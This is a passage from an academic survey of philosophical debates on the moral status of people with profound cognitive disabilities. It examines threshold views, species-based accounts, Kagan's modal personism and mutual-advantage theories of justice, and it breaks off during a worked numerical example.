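This makes it hard to believe both that all persons are equal and that persons rank far above all other animals. The article compares a dolphin just below the threshold with a three-year-old child just above it. If the child ranks only a little above the dolphin and is an adult's equal, then the adult also ranks only a little above the dolphin. The article concludes that we should give up the idea that persons rank far above all other animals.

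A woman with a profound intellectual disability who falls just short of a sharp threshold for full moral status would stay below it for life. This makes the threshold different from the voting age, which a defender of sharp lines could cite because nothing special happens at eighteen. A seventeen-year-old has only a year to wait. The article's view helps the woman, because her interests would count nearly as much as those of people just above the line. It does much less for someone far below the line.

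### McMahan's argument

McMahan has developed the case for excluding some people in several works, including *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). Its main steps are these:

1. A being's moral status gives everyone, strangers included, a reason to treat it well for its own sake. The ground of that status must therefore be something about the being itself, and not someone else's attachment to it.
2. The features that explain why killing a person is worse than killing a rabbit are psychological capacities, such as self-consciousness and the ability to act on reasons.
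3. Membership of a biological species is not itself a feature of this kind.
4. Some human beings have never had these capacities and have no potential to develop them.
5. Some animals have psychological capacities that are at least as high.
6. These human beings therefore fall below the threshold of respect, and their status is no higher than that of animals with comparable capacities.

Most of the controversy is about the third and fourth steps. Accounts that base worth on human nature concern the third. If the third step is true, and the fourth is true of anyone, the conclusion is hard to avoid without some other basis for status.

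On McMahan's view, we may not kill one person above the threshold to save several others, but we may decide what to do with a being below it by what produces the most good overall, counting that being's own good. He also thinks that death is not very bad for most animals. The disabled man's interests would still count, but so would the money that other people could save by no longer caring for him. Usefulness can therefore help to decide what happens to people below the threshold, though it does not affect the status of anyone above it. McMahan accepts weaker limits on how we treat the most severely impaired human beings, but he also argues that we should treat animals much better than we do, and he does not infer that we may treat these human beings as we now treat animals.

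McMahan makes a parallel argument about aid in *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* (1996). Many people think society owes extra resources to the most severely impaired because they are so badly off. McMahan replies that if a low level of well-being creates such a claim, a dog with the same capacities must have it too. Most people would answer that the dog is not unfortunate, because it has a good life for a dog. McMahan rejects this answer, which brings species back into the argument by measuring a life against what is normal for its species.

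### Singer's comparison with animals

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer reaches a similar conclusion without a threshold of respect. He holds that any being that can feel pain or pleasure has interests, and comparable interests count equally whoever has them. The disabled man's toothache matters as much as the retired worker's, and no more than an equally painful toothache in a dog.

Barclay's *Cognitive Disability and Social Inequality* explains that, for Singer, only a person can have an interest in going on living, and that infants, most animals and some people with severe cognitive disabilities are not persons in his sense. On this view, killing one of them painlessly is wrong only because of its effects on others. In our cases, the disabled woman's family would be devastated by her death, but nobody would grieve for the disabled man. Singer's account therefore gives the man strong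 protection against being caused pain but very little against being killed, and the cost of his care would count as a reason for killing him.

### Replies on behalf of people with profound disabilities

The fourth step of McMahan's argument is partly a factual claim, and Kittay doubts that it is true of anyone (see section 1). McMahan's descriptions of the people it covers also vary. In 1996 he had in mind people who lack self-consciousness and are almost entirely unresponsive to their surroundings and to other people, and he explicitly excluded those with mild or moderate impairments. The disabled woman in our cases responds to familiar voices, so she may not be one of them. *Cognitive Surrogacy, Assisted Participation, and Moral Status*, by Wasserman and McMahan, discusses people who lack self-consciousness, practical reason and any potential for them, a group that might include her. Barclay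 notes that there is little agreement on who falls into the "severe" and "profound" categories.

Uncertainty about whether someone is a person is a reason for caution, because treating a person as a non-person is a far worse mistake than treating a non-person too well. This caution would protect both disabled adults for their own sakes, because they may be persons. But the case for caution weakens as evidence about a particular individual improves.

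Some philosophers hold that an infant already has full moral status because she has the potential to reason. Joel Feinberg objected that a potential president of the United States has no right to command the army. Defenders can reply that we do treat people with potential differently. We give extra lessons to children who may become fine musicians, and we would wrong children if we didn't prepare them to vote. These examples show that potential can justify special treatment now, but not that it gives a being all the protection it would have if the potential were fulfilled. Appeals to potential also tend to cover embryos, which some of their supporters do not want.

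Potential cannot explain the worth of people with permanent impairments from birth. For someone who has lost these capacities, as the retired worker might if he developed dementia, one could appeal to the past. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry finds it unclear how to defend the idea that a capacity someone no longer has still gives them status.

Another reply is that other people can supply the missing abilities. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposes that guardians should vote and serve on juries on behalf of people with the most severe cognitive disabilities. She already accepts that these people have equal dignity, and thinks equal respect requires this arrangement. Wasserman and McMahan argue that the guardian's act would still not be the disabled person's own. A guardian on a jury has to use her own judgement, and there would be no point in bringing the disabled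 person into the jury room. Nussbaum objects that any reason for excluding disabled people would also exclude voters who know nothing about the candidates. Wasserman and McMahan reply that uninformed people do vote, though badly, while people who cannot form a judgement cannot vote at all.

They add that nobody thinks a twelve-year-old lacks dignity because she cannot vote. The point also supports the disabled adults' claim to full moral status. If that status does not include a right to vote, then being unable to vote is no evidence that someone lacks the status.

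Another way to include more people is to choose a less demanding capacity. Agnieszka Jaworska argues that the capacity to care about something, which is more than wanting it, is enough for full moral status. The disabled woman may care about her family, and the man may care about a nurse he has known for years. A person with no such attachments, or none that anyone can detect, would need some other basis for that status.

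Barclay thinks the debate about moral status matters less to disabled people than philosophers suppose. She describes a care home where staff walk into bedrooms without knocking, too few workers are on duty to help everyone eat and wash, and residents rarely see friends or family. She argues that to condemn this we need only agree that the residents have some moral status, not that it equals everyone else's. She also takes the obvious harm to such people as evidence against theories that give them no status. She cites an evaluation of more than 620 inspection reports on Irish care homes, which found that residents with intellectual disabilities experienced daily restrictions, abuse and neglect.

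Her argument covers how the staff treat the disabled man from day to day, but it is weaker when his interests conflict with other people's. If a hospital has only one free bed, or a government must choose between funding his care home and a school, it matters a great deal whether his interests count as much as anyone else's.

### Indirect protection

Theories based on capacities can still give reasons to protect people who lack them. Killing an infant would devastate her parents and might damage the killer's character. The American philosopher Mary Anne Warren adds that permitting infanticide would deprive prospective adoptive parents of a child.

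Kant reasoned this way about animals. He thought that a person who is cruel to animals may become cruel to human beings, and that we should therefore treat animals well even though they lack moral status. A Kantian could extend the argument to the two disabled adults, since a nurse who gets used to handling them roughly may start to handle other patients roughly.

Officials would also make mistakes if a society protected only human beings who passed a test of reasoning. They would set the test at different levels, apply it carelessly, and exclude some human beings who are persons. Drug convicts, for example, might lose their protection because officials despised them. A rule that every human being has full moral status is easier to apply and harder to abuse. It would protect the disabled man as fully as it protects a judge, and nobody would have to assess him. Of the indirect reasons, this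 is the most useful to him, because it doesn't depend on anyone's affection.

Indirect reasons concern other people's interests, as section 1 noted, so they create no duty to the disabled man himself. They would also disappear if killing him did not affect other people. Suppose a nurse kills him painlessly in his sleep and nobody ever finds out. He has no parents to grieve, her character does not change, and the rule protecting everyone else survives because no one knows she broke it. If only indirect reasons protected him, she would have wronged nobody.

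## Worth that comes from being human

If a nurse kills the disabled man and nobody ever finds out, most people would say that she wrongs him, even though he cannot reason and nobody will miss him. The simplest explanation is that he is a human being. Philosophers who accept this have to explain why being human matters, and their answers differ widely.

### The substance view

The philosopher Patrick Lee and the legal scholar Robert George think that people have worth because of the kind of thing they are. Lee and George (2008), in *The Nature and Basis of Human Dignity*, call each person a substance, meaning a thing that remains the same individual while its features change. A woman who grows old and loses her sight is the same substance throughout. Their argument runs as follows:

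1. Persons are valuable themselves, and are not just containers for valuable features such as intelligence.
2. If worth depended on a feature that comes in degrees, worth would come in degrees too. Some people would then be worth more than others, and some animals more than some people.
3. Worth must therefore depend on something that does not come in degrees, and what kind of substance a being is does not.
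4. The kind that matters is one with a rational nature, which includes a natural capacity for conceptual thought and free choice.
5. Every human being has this nature from the beginning of life until death, including people who will never be able to use it.
6. Every human being therefore has full and equal worth.

In support of the first claim, Lee and George argue that if children were only containers for something valuable, it would not be wrong to kill one child in order to have two more later. Their case for a rational nature starts from the things we pursue for their own sakes, such as health, knowledge and friendship. Someone who sees a baby drowning in a shallow pool recognises at once that a life worth saving is in danger, so he does not think that life is good only when it is his own. Lee and George argue that race, sex and age are irrelevant to whether another being's good matters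 as mine does, but that the power to direct one's life by reason is relevant. They add that I expect other people to respect my interests, so I would be inconsistent if I did not respect theirs.

Lee and George think disability can stop a human being from developing reason without changing what kind of being they are. *The Dignity of Human Life*, an essay that defends a similar view, gives the example of a baby born without much of her brain. We call that part of the brain "missing" because a human body ought to have it, whereas nobody says an oyster is missing a brain. A baby who is too ill to feed is still a mammal, and by the same reasoning a baby who is too ill ever to think is still a rational kind of being.

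On this view, both disabled adults have the same worth as the retired worker. So would a Martian with a rational nature, because Lee and George do not base worth on membership of the human species. They hold that it is always wrong to kill an innocent human being intentionally, so neither a famine nor a change in public opinion could justify killing the disabled man. His claim to care is less definite. We must take his well-being into account and treat him as we would want others to treat us, but *The Dignity of Human Life* allows that we can have good reasons to forgo some means of prolonging a life.

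The view also covers embryos, and Lee and George accept that it implies that abortion and research that destroys embryos are wrong. Anyone who thinks an early embryo has much less worth than a newborn has to reject one of their premises.

### Can an unused nature give someone worth?

Lee and George discuss an objection to their claim about degrees, which is that the natural capacity to reason seems to come in degrees too. They reply that worth depends on having a rational nature, however well or badly its powers develop. Some animals have better camouflage than others, but all animals are equally mortal, because mortality comes with being an animal. This explains how people with very different abilities could have equal worth, but it does not show that their nature is what gives them worth.

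Even if persons themselves are valuable, their worth could still depend on a feature they have, just as we can value a painting itself because of its beauty. Lee and George accept that someone could consistently value persons in this way, but they think it simpler to suppose that what has worth and what gives it worth are the same.

Wolterstorff's comparison with a broken car expressed doubt that a nature gives much worth to someone who cannot use its powers. The reasons Lee and George give for valuing a rational nature strengthen this doubt, because they mostly concern using it. We expect respect from people who can understand the demand, and we cooperate with people who are able to. The disabled man may never be able to understand such a demand or cooperate. Lee and George include him by counting anyone who has these powers "potentially", as part of his nature, but their critics question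 whether that kind of potential is enough.

In *Our Fellow Creatures*, McMahan (2005) objects to the idea that we should treat individuals according to what is characteristic of their kind. He imagines that the doctrine of original sin is true and human beings deserve hell unless Jesus saves them, but that God has made one woman who is free of original sin and has never heard of Jesus. If what matters is the nature of her kind, she deserves hell like any other unsaved human, but a just God would surely judge her by whether she herself is sinful. McMahan suspects that the appeal to kinds attracts people mainly because it raises someone's status in the cases they have in mind.

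This is a strong objection to the view that worth depends on what is typical of a species. Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, gives another. Suppose gene editing splits humanity into two species, and by a freak mutation every child in one species, but only a few in the other, is born with the same severe cognitive impairment. If moral status depended on what is typical of a species, the children in the first species would have a lower status than equally impaired children in the second.

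Lee and George can answer both objections, because they do not define human nature by what most people are like. They think each human being has a rational nature, so the impaired children would all have one, while the woman without original sin would lack only a sinful nature. But they then have to explain in what sense the disabled man has a capacity that his brain can never support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral status presents this as a dilemma. If belonging to a rational kind requires being able to reason at some time, many severely impaired people do not belong to it. If it requires only something like having certain genes, they do belong, but it is unclear why the genes matter morally.

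A soul would solve this problem, as it did for Vallier. Lee and George's argument contains no premise about God, but they write that human beings are oriented towards reason partly in "the non-material aspect of themselves", and that impediments may prevent its full development "at least in this life". McMahan thinks that anyone who appeals to the soul must say when in evolution it first appeared and what happens to it when an embryo splits into identical twins. *The Dignity of Human Life* claims to explain dignity in "this-worldly terms" by relying on what a human body is for. Biologists do say that a heart is for pumping blood, but the claim that a body ought to support thought is about healthy development. Someone can accept it while doubting that it gives the body's owner any particular worth.

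### The charge of speciesism

Peter Singer would call it speciesism to give the disabled man more protection than an animal with the same abilities just because he is human. The philosopher Simon Cushing quotes Singer's definition of speciesism as "a prejudice or attitude of bias" in favour of one's own species and against others. Singer compares it to racism and sexism because he thinks all three treat individuals differently based on a characteristic that does not matter morally.

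The philosopher Bonnie Steinbock replied that we treat animals differently because they differ from us in ways that could matter morally, not because they have fur and feathers. This is a good defence of giving a builder more protection than a cow, since the builder can make plans and take responsibility for what she does. But it does not explain why the disabled man should have more protection than a cow if he can do neither.

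Some people answer Singer by comparing the human species to a family. A mother may do more for her own child than for a stranger's, and nobody calls her prejudiced. McMahan agrees that some relationships give people special reasons, but he doubts that sharing a species is one of them. He thinks it is more like belonging to the same race, since both are matters of biology and ancestry. It is not a personal relationship like that of parent and child, and the disabled man cannot share other people's values as fellow citizens sometimes do. McMahan argues that even if loyalty to the species helps severely impaired people, it harms a far greater number of animals by encouraging us to treat their interests as unimportant.

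The family comparison would in any case provide only a limited kind of worth. Intelligent Martians who visited the earth would not be related to the disabled man, so they would have no reason of this kind to protect him. According to McMahan, they would have to treat him well, but only for the sake of other human beings, much as we should treat someone's pet well for the sake of its owner.

### Williams on siding with human beings

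The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended what he called "the human prejudice". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on cognitive disability, he argued that nobody can rank the world's inhabitants in absolute terms, because that would require the universe to have a point of view. Human beings can judge only by human concerns. On this view, even philosophers who think reason gives a being special worth are relying on something that human beings happen to value.

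Williams also rejected the comparison with racism. If someone asks why a firefighter should enter a burning house, "there's a human being in there" seems a complete answer. Even committed racists seldom treat race as a complete answer, and usually claim instead that other races are less intelligent or more dangerous. People also appeal to common humanity when they argue against racism. Williams thought that human beings are like people who share a culture, and that we fail to notice this because no other creature can "answer back".

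This view supports the disabled man's claim in one respect, because he is as much a member of the human species as someone with a large family. But people can be loyal to a group without being equally loyal to all its members, and most people care far more about their own children than about strangers. Williams therefore gives us a reason to side with the man against a tiger, but not clearly a reason to spend as much on him as on a gifted child.

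Williams thought that if more advanced creatures arrived and invited us to give up our attachments and join them, our loyalty to human life would give us a reason to refuse, though not necessarily a decisive one. The same reasoning would give those creatures a reason to favour their own kind over us. Anyone who thinks they would wrong us by farming us must therefore believe that our worth does not depend on anyone's loyalty to their own kind.

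Even if Williams is right that the universe has no point of view, Singer could still be right about animals. A woman who campaigns against factory farms because she cannot bear the suffering of pigs is also judging by human concerns. So the fact that all our values are human values does not settle whether we should care most about human beings or about everything that suffers.

### Diamond on the concept of a human being

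Williams and McMahan disagree about whether membership of a biological species is a good reason for partiality. The American philosopher Cora Diamond thinks this is the wrong question, because we do not normally use "human being" as a biological term.

Diamond (1978), in *Eating Meat and Eating People*, criticises a common argument for treating animals better. According to this argument, if we may eat animals because they are not rational, we may also eat people whose brain damage prevents them from ever speaking. Diamond thinks this misdescribes why we do not eat people. Learning what a human being is includes learning that people have names and that we do not eat them, even when they are dead; we do not infer this from their abilities. A person who has died in a car crash has no abilities or interests left, yet nobody concludes that we may eat the body. Gleeson's *Eating Meat and Reading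 Diamond* (2008) uses Diamond's paper to argue against the common view among philosophers that being human plays no important part in moral thinking.

In a later essay that McMahan quotes, Diamond describes a "feeling of solidarity in mysterious origin and uncertain fate" that binds us to one another. She extends it to the dead, the unborn and people who cannot speak, and denies that she is deriving a duty from a property we all share. Stephen Mulhall, a philosopher who holds a similar view, adds that severely disabled people cannot join fully in human life because of "shocks and ills" that could have struck any of us. On this account, the disabled man is still one of us and has suffered a misfortune, which a dog with similar abilities has not.

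McMahan replies that if sharing in human life means sharing language and culture, the most severely impaired people do not share in it. If something less is enough, some animals share in it more fully than those people do. He quotes George Pitcher's memoir, which describes Pitcher's two dogs as "our surrogate children" and his concern for them as being as strong as a devoted father's. McMahan also objects to the idea that the man is one of us simply because we recognise him as such. It would mean that cognitively disabled people had a lower moral status when others shut them away in dismal institutions and forgot them than they have now, which he finds unacceptable.

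A follower of Diamond can partly answer the point about institutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Peter Byrne thinks we can criticise one moral practice by drawing on others. Parents who sent a disabled son to an institution had given him a name, and they would have buried him in a grave, not on a rubbish heap. A critic could have told them that neglecting him was inconsistent with treating him as a human being in these other ways. His worth then depends less on what people happen to think at any one time, but this argument would not help him in a society whose practices all excluded him.

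Diamond deliberately restates the belief that human beings have a special worth, because she does not think it rests on any more basic fact. Byrne doubts that respect is more obviously owed to beings with a rational nature than to human beings. Curtis and Vehmas argue that we are more certain that all human beings are morally equal than of any argument against it. They model this on Moore's claim that he was surer that he had hands than of any sceptic's proof that he might not. Many people have been just as certain that their own race or sex ranked above others, and McMahan objects that even firm convictions about moral status must face criticism, especially when they conflict with other convictions.

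Diamond's view does not require a religious premise, although a believer could easily accept it. Its main weakness is that her concept of a human being leaves hard cases open. People who agree with Diamond disagree about whether an early embryo is a human being in her sense, and the concept does not settle the question. It clearly rules out eating the disabled man or using him in painful experiments, but it gives much less guidance on how much money a society must spend on his care.

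### Kagan on people who could have been persons

Shelly Kagan agrees with Singer's critics that most people are not simply prejudiced, but he does not think they really care about species. *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, a blog post about one of his lectures, reports his example of Superman, who comes from another planet. Nobody thinks Superman matters less because he belongs to another species. Kagan concludes that most of us give a higher status to persons, meaning beings who are self-conscious and at least minimally rational.

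In *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, Kagan (2015) writes that he long found Singer's charge of speciesism compelling but now doubts it. To include people with severe cognitive disabilities, his alternative holds that it also matters whether someone could have been a person. He calls those who could have been persons "modal persons", since philosophers use "modal" for facts about what is possible. He is not confident that this alternative can be defended.

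Suppose neither of the two disabled adults is a person in Kagan's sense. If a lack of oxygen at birth caused the woman's disability, she would probably have been a person if the birth had gone well, so she is a modal person. If the man's disability comes from a gene he has had since conception, his status depends on whether he could have existed without it or whether his parents would have had a different child instead. Kagan thinks a small genetic change would probably have left him the same individual, so he counts the man as a modal person too. But Kagan's intuition is that the man would rank no higher than an animal with similar abilities if the gene were essential to his identity.

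The man's lack of family therefore does not affect his status, but the cause of his disability may affect it greatly. In a 2019 book, Kagan also treats the possibility of having been a person as a matter of degree. Someone who came very close to being a person counts for more than someone who would have needed a very different start in life to be one. On this view, both adults have a higher status than an animal with the same abilities, but not necessarily the same status as each other or as the retired worker. The view falls short as an account of equal worth, and Kagan does not present it as one.

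McMahan, in *On 'Modal Personism'*, doubts that it covers even this much. He thinks each of us is essentially a conscious mind, which begins to exist only when the brain can support consciousness. In most cases of severe congenital impairment, the damage happens before then, so there was never a conscious being who could have become a person. On his view, the woman could have been a person but the man could not.

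McMahan also asks about healthy newborn babies, who are not yet persons but still have the chance to become persons. If Kagan counts only those who have lost that chance, a baby born without the upper part of the brain has a higher status than a healthy one, which is impossible to believe. If he counts those who still have the chance, a fetus late in pregnancy may matter more than the disabled man, because it is closer to being a person than he ever was.

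Counting those who still have the chance to become persons could also include animals. DeGrazia (2016), in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, and McMahan both imagine a genetic treatment that gradually makes a dog's brain grow until the dog can reason. DeGrazia argues that it would still be the same dog, just as each of us is the same individual as the newborn we once were. Once the treatment existed, an untreated dog could have been a person, so on this view she would rank above a human whose genes meant he could never have been one.

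Kagan can say that dogs today are at most very weak modal persons, because they could have become persons only if the world had been very different. This reply works only if possibility comes in degrees, and Lloyd argues that an all-or-nothing version would be implausible. He imagines a milder treatment that makes dogs somewhat more intelligent. Vets give it widely to puppies, but a dog called Rover misses out because of a mix-up. On Kagan's view, Rover's status is higher because he came very close to being more intelligent. If possibility were all or nothing, then at some point in the treatment's spread, slightly wider use would suddenly raise the status of every untreated dog. If possibility comes in degrees, there is no sudden jump, but Rover still ranks above today's dogs, although his mind is no different from theirs. A defender of Kagan could accept this, since the woman's higher status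 also comes from something that nearly happened. But then chance events around Rover, rather than anything about him, determine how much his pain matters.

DeGrazia compares the disabled woman's case to that of a kicker in American football who narrowly misses a field goal. His supporters may regret a near miss more than a hopeless attempt, but the team gets no points for it. Similarly, we may reasonably regret that someone lost the chance to be a person without concluding that the loss gives her a higher status.

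Lloyd thinks Kagan's best defence is that possibility matters because bad luck should not be able to take away someone's moral status. He rejects this defence by comparing two poor children. One child's parents lost a fortune on the stock market just before the birth, and the other's family has been poor for generations. The first child came much closer to being rich, yet both have the same claim to help. Kagan also allows good luck to raise status. If a dog were born with a human mind through a genetic fluke, he would give it the status of a person. The appeal to luck does not explain why good luck should count when bad luck does not.

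Kagan wants to go "beyond the mere appeal to brute intuition" and explain why possible personhood matters. Adam James Roberts, who quotes this remark in *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism*, doubts that anyone will succeed. Kagan's proposal needs no religious premise, but without such an explanation, it mainly describes a belief that many people already hold about the severely impaired.

Lloyd thinks everyone who ranks human beings above other animals faces the same choice. If they base the ranking on actual abilities, they leave out some human beings. If they base it on species or on what someone could have been, it is hard to see why that should matter so much. Like Singer, he avoids the choice by giving the same status to every being that can feel or act on its desires. But Lloyd also thinks people without cognitive impairments usually have more to lose, so many who accept his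 view would give a hospital's last free bed to a judge rather than to the disabled man.

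## Agreement for mutual advantage

Mutual-advantage theorists suppose that people mainly want things for themselves, and ask which rules such people would agree to because each of them would be better off. Unlike most of the accounts so far, theirs does not rely on a fact about a person, or about how God regards that person, that gives everyone else a reason to protect him or her. People would readily agree to a ban on killing, since nearly everybody would rather live among people who observe it. The theory has much more difficulty justifying protection for someone whose agreement nobody needs.

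### Hobbes on price and peace

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that the worth of a man is, "as of all other things, his price", meaning what others would give for the use of his power. A good general is therefore worth more in war than in peace, while the opposite is true of an honest judge. Hobbes used "dignity" for the value that the state puts on someone, for example by giving him an office, whereas Kant later made dignity the opposite of price.

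By this measure the disabled man in our cases is worth nothing, because nobody would pay for the use of his power. But Hobbes did not make people's safety depend on their price. He argued that without a government strong enough to keep the peace, people would live in constant fear of one another, and their lives would be "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". Nobody is strong enough to feel safe, because even the weakest person can kill the strongest by trickery or with the help of others. Everyone therefore has a reason to give up the freedom to attack others if others do the same, and to obey a ruler who enforces the agreement.

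This explains why strong people should make peace with weak ones who could still plot against them, but not why they should make peace with the disabled man, who cannot. Hobbes wrote that there is no law over "natural fools, children, or madmen", any more than over animals, because they have never been able to make a covenant or understand what one involves. He meant that they cannot be guilty of injustice, but it also follows that they take no part in the agreement that protects everyone else.

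Yet Hobbes thought the state should provide by law for people who become unable to support themselves through unavoidable accident, because he thought it would be uncharitable of a ruler to leave them to the uncertainty of private charity. This reason is humane, but it does not show that the citizens who pay for the care gain anything from it.

### Hume's weaker creatures

Fear of attack mainly supports rules that make people leave one another alone. To explain why anyone should share, mutual-advantage theorists usually appeal to what people gain by working together. The Scottish philosopher David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens at different times. Each would harvest more with the other's help, but neither wants to help first in case the other does not return the favour, so both may work alone and lose part of their crops. Hume thought that people gradually learn to keep such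 arrangements because they see what they lose by breaking them. In his view the rules of justice developed this way. They protect people's possessions, let them transfer property by consent, and require them to keep promises.

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought "the laws of humanity" would bind us to give these creatures "gentle usage", but that justice, strictly speaking, would not restrain us, and they could have no rights or property.

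Hume regarded duties of humanity as binding. Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, points out that in Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* a father is morally obliged to look after his children, and a rich man to share with people in need. British parishes at the time had a legal duty to support their destitute residents out of local property taxes, and Sugden suggests that Hume may have seen this as putting the duty of humanity into law.

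On Hume's view, others owe the disabled man gentle treatment, but the duty comes from human sympathy, which Hume knew easily fails. He wrote that Europeans in the Americas had been tempted to think themselves as far above the native peoples as we would be above the weak creatures he had imagined, and had "thrown off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". Sugden notes that Hume does not explain why the Europeans' conduct was unjust as well as inhumane. The most likely explanation is that the native peoples, unlike the imaginary creatures, could resist and had much to trade.

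Andreou (2017), in *Advantage, Restraint, and the Circumstances of Justice*, argues against Hume that rules limiting what each side may take can benefit both sides even when their power is far from equal. For example, a strong people might gain more by trading with a weaker one than by robbing it. This argument extends justice to the weak only if the strong gain from dealing fairly with them.

### Gauthier's cooperative surplus

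The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier worked out the most complete modern theory of this kind in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He wanted to show that it is rational to be moral even for someone who does not care about other people. But each party to an agreement does best if everyone else keeps it and he breaks it, and if they all reason this way, they all end up worse off than if they had all kept it. Gauthier replied that people who train themselves to keep agreements with others who do the same will find partners, while cheats will not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, many commentators doubt that this solves the problem.

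The cooperative surplus is how much more people have when they cooperate than when they don't. Suppose a builder can earn 10 alone and a carpenter can earn 20, but together they can earn 60, so the surplus is 30. In Gauthier's bargain, each starts by claiming as much as possible, the entire surplus of 30, and then makes concessions. He argued that rational bargainers would choose the division that makes the largest concession as small as possible, with each concession measured as a share of that person's first claim. If each takes 15, both have given up half of their claim, and any other division would make one of them give up more than half. The builder ends up with 25 and the carpenter with 35.

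Adapting an idea from Locke, Gauthier also held that nobody may enter the bargain with gains made by leaving others worse off. Otherwise the losers would have little reason to keep the agreement.

Suppose the disabled man joins the builder and the carpenter. He earns nothing and his care costs 12, so the three of them have 48 to live on instead of 60. He adds nothing to the surplus, so he has nothing to bargain with, and the other two are better off without him. The limit on starting positions does not help him either if its purpose is to make agreements last, because nobody needs him to keep one.

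Gauthier accepted this result. He wrote that animals, the unborn and "the congenitally handicapped and defective" all "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, quotes the philosopher Peter Vallentyne, who calls this Gauthier's "hard line" and says it also excludes future generations. Gauthier advised readers whose moral intuitions conflicted with his view to ask how much weight such an objection could have "if morality is to fit within the domain of rational choice".

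Gauthier's position is consistent, but it weakens his answer to the sceptic he wanted to persuade. Someone who asks why he should be moral is usually asking about the duty not to let helpless people starve, as well as the duty to keep bargains. Gauthier gives him a reason to keep bargains but says the other duty falls outside a morality based on mutual advantage.

### The vulnerability objection

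Gauthier's critics treat this result as a reason to reject mutual-advantage theory. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, sets out the vulnerability objection, which runs as follows:

1. According to mutual-advantage theory, justice consists of the rules that self-interested people would agree to because each of them gains.
2. Such people would share the cooperative surplus only with those whose inclusion does not leave them worse off.
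3. Some people will always take more from the surplus than they can add to it.
4. The theory therefore gives these people no claim of justice to a share.
5. But it is unjust to let people starve because they are too ill or disabled to work.
6. Mutual-advantage theory is therefore not an adequate account of justice.

In a later Swedish article, Eriksson (2024) writes that philosophers have often seen this as the most serious criticism of the theory.

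The objection does not depend on people being unable to agree to anything. Eggers explains in *Applied ethics A challenge to contractarianism* that modern theorists such as Gauthier have a purely hypothetical agreement in mind. Including an infant or a person in a coma therefore depends on whether the others would gain by it, not on whether that person could actually sign. Contributing a little does not help much, because someone who packs boxes for an hour a day may still cost more than she produces.

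For this reason mutual-advantage theory leaves out some people whom Kant's theory clearly protects. The paralysed woman who will never earn enough to pay her nurses is in the same position as the disabled man. Van Schoelandt adds that in a modern economy many people may produce little surplus while others produce a great deal, so the line between those who cover their own costs and those who do not may run through the working population. The political theorist Robert Goodin, whom Eriksson cites, points out that the line does not follow national borders either, since many foreigners help to produce a country's wealth and some of its citizens never do.

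Temporary helplessness is less of a problem for mutual-advantage theories. Van Schoelandt remarks that hardly any society thinks people lose their claims to justice when they fall asleep, and that mutual-advantage theorists can easily explain why, since sleepers wake up and cooperate again. The same explanation covers the infant in our cases, though an infant takes much longer to become able to cooperate.

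A mutual-advantage theorist could accept the conclusion, as Gauthier did, or agree with Hume that letting the man starve would be wrong but not unjust. The other option is to deny that self-interested people would share only with contributors.

### Vanderschraaf's game

The American philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf (2011) argues in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* that the objection assumes a "Contribution Requirement", under which the surplus goes only to people who can and do contribute to it. Self-interested people need to withhold benefits from those who could contribute but refuse, because otherwise everyone would be tempted to refuse. But people who cannot contribute are not refusing, so there is no need to deter them.

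Vanderschraaf tests the idea with a game that he develops further in his book *Strategic Justice* (2019). Its members meet in pairs, over and over again, with no fixed end, and chance decides which part each of them plays:

- A provider produces a good and decides how much of it to offer the other person.
- An active recipient can accept the offer or destroy the good, so that neither of them gets anything.
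- An inactive recipient can do nothing, and gets whatever the provider chooses to give.

Everyone is sometimes inactive, as people are when they are ill. Inactive recipients cannot retaliate, so a provider is tempted to keep the whole good. Vanderschraaf's solution is a rule that providers must offer half of the good to anyone who is innocent and nothing to anyone who is guilty. A member becomes guilty by offering an innocent person less than half. Active recipients must accept offers from innocent providers and destroy the good if the provider is guilty, however generous the offer.

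Suppose a provider keeps a whole meal that he ought to have shared with an inactive recipient. He eats better that day, but he is now guilty. Other providers give him nothing when he is a recipient, and active recipients destroy what he produces. He can still keep a whole meal when he provides and the recipient is inactive, but he goes hungry in every other round. Unless he expects to be in that position most of the time, or the game is likely to end soon, he does better to share. The members who punish him stay innocent, because the rule requires them to share only with innocent people.

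The members also prefer this arrangement to one where providers share only with active recipients. A hungry person would rather have half a meal every day than a whole meal on most days and nothing when he is ill.

Some members might be unlucky and meet inactive recipients more often. Vanderschraaf considers a member who meets only inactive recipients when he is the provider, so he must always give half to someone who could not have punished him. This member still gains from sharing with everyone if he is inactive himself more than 29.29% of the time.

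A simple calculation gives the same figure. Suppose half a meal is worth about 0.7071 of a whole one, the square root of a half, because the first mouthfuls matter most. If everyone shares, this member gets 0.7071 in each round. If nobody shares with inactive people, he gets 1 when he provides and 0 when he is inactive, so his average is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the fraction of the time he is inactive. He prefers sharing when 0.7071 is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is greater than 0.2929.

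Since the rule demands contributions only from those able to make them, it can also cover people who are inactive all their lives. Vanderschraaf even thinks the danger for mutual-advantage theory is that it may include too much. He argues that without the Contribution Requirement, a society might have to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and certain animals.

### Whether able people would choose to include everyone

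Vanderschraaf's game resembles an older one that Sugden based on a real practice. In some working-class communities in Britain before the welfare state, when a worker fell ill, his workmates took up a collection for him. In Sugden's model, one worker falls sick in each round and the others contribute, provided the sick worker is in "good standing". Workers lose their good standing when they fail to pay, and regain it by paying the next time they are supposed to.

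In a made-up example, with numbers that are not from Sugden or Vanderschraaf, a group has nine able members and one who can never contribute. In each round, one of the ten, drawn at random, is sick. Every able member who is well contributes 1, and each contribution is worth 5 to the sick person.

- If the collection covers everyone, an able member is sick in one round out of ten and receives eight payments, worth 40 to her. That averages 4 a round. She pays 1 in the other nine rounds, which averages 0.9, so she gains 3.1 a round.
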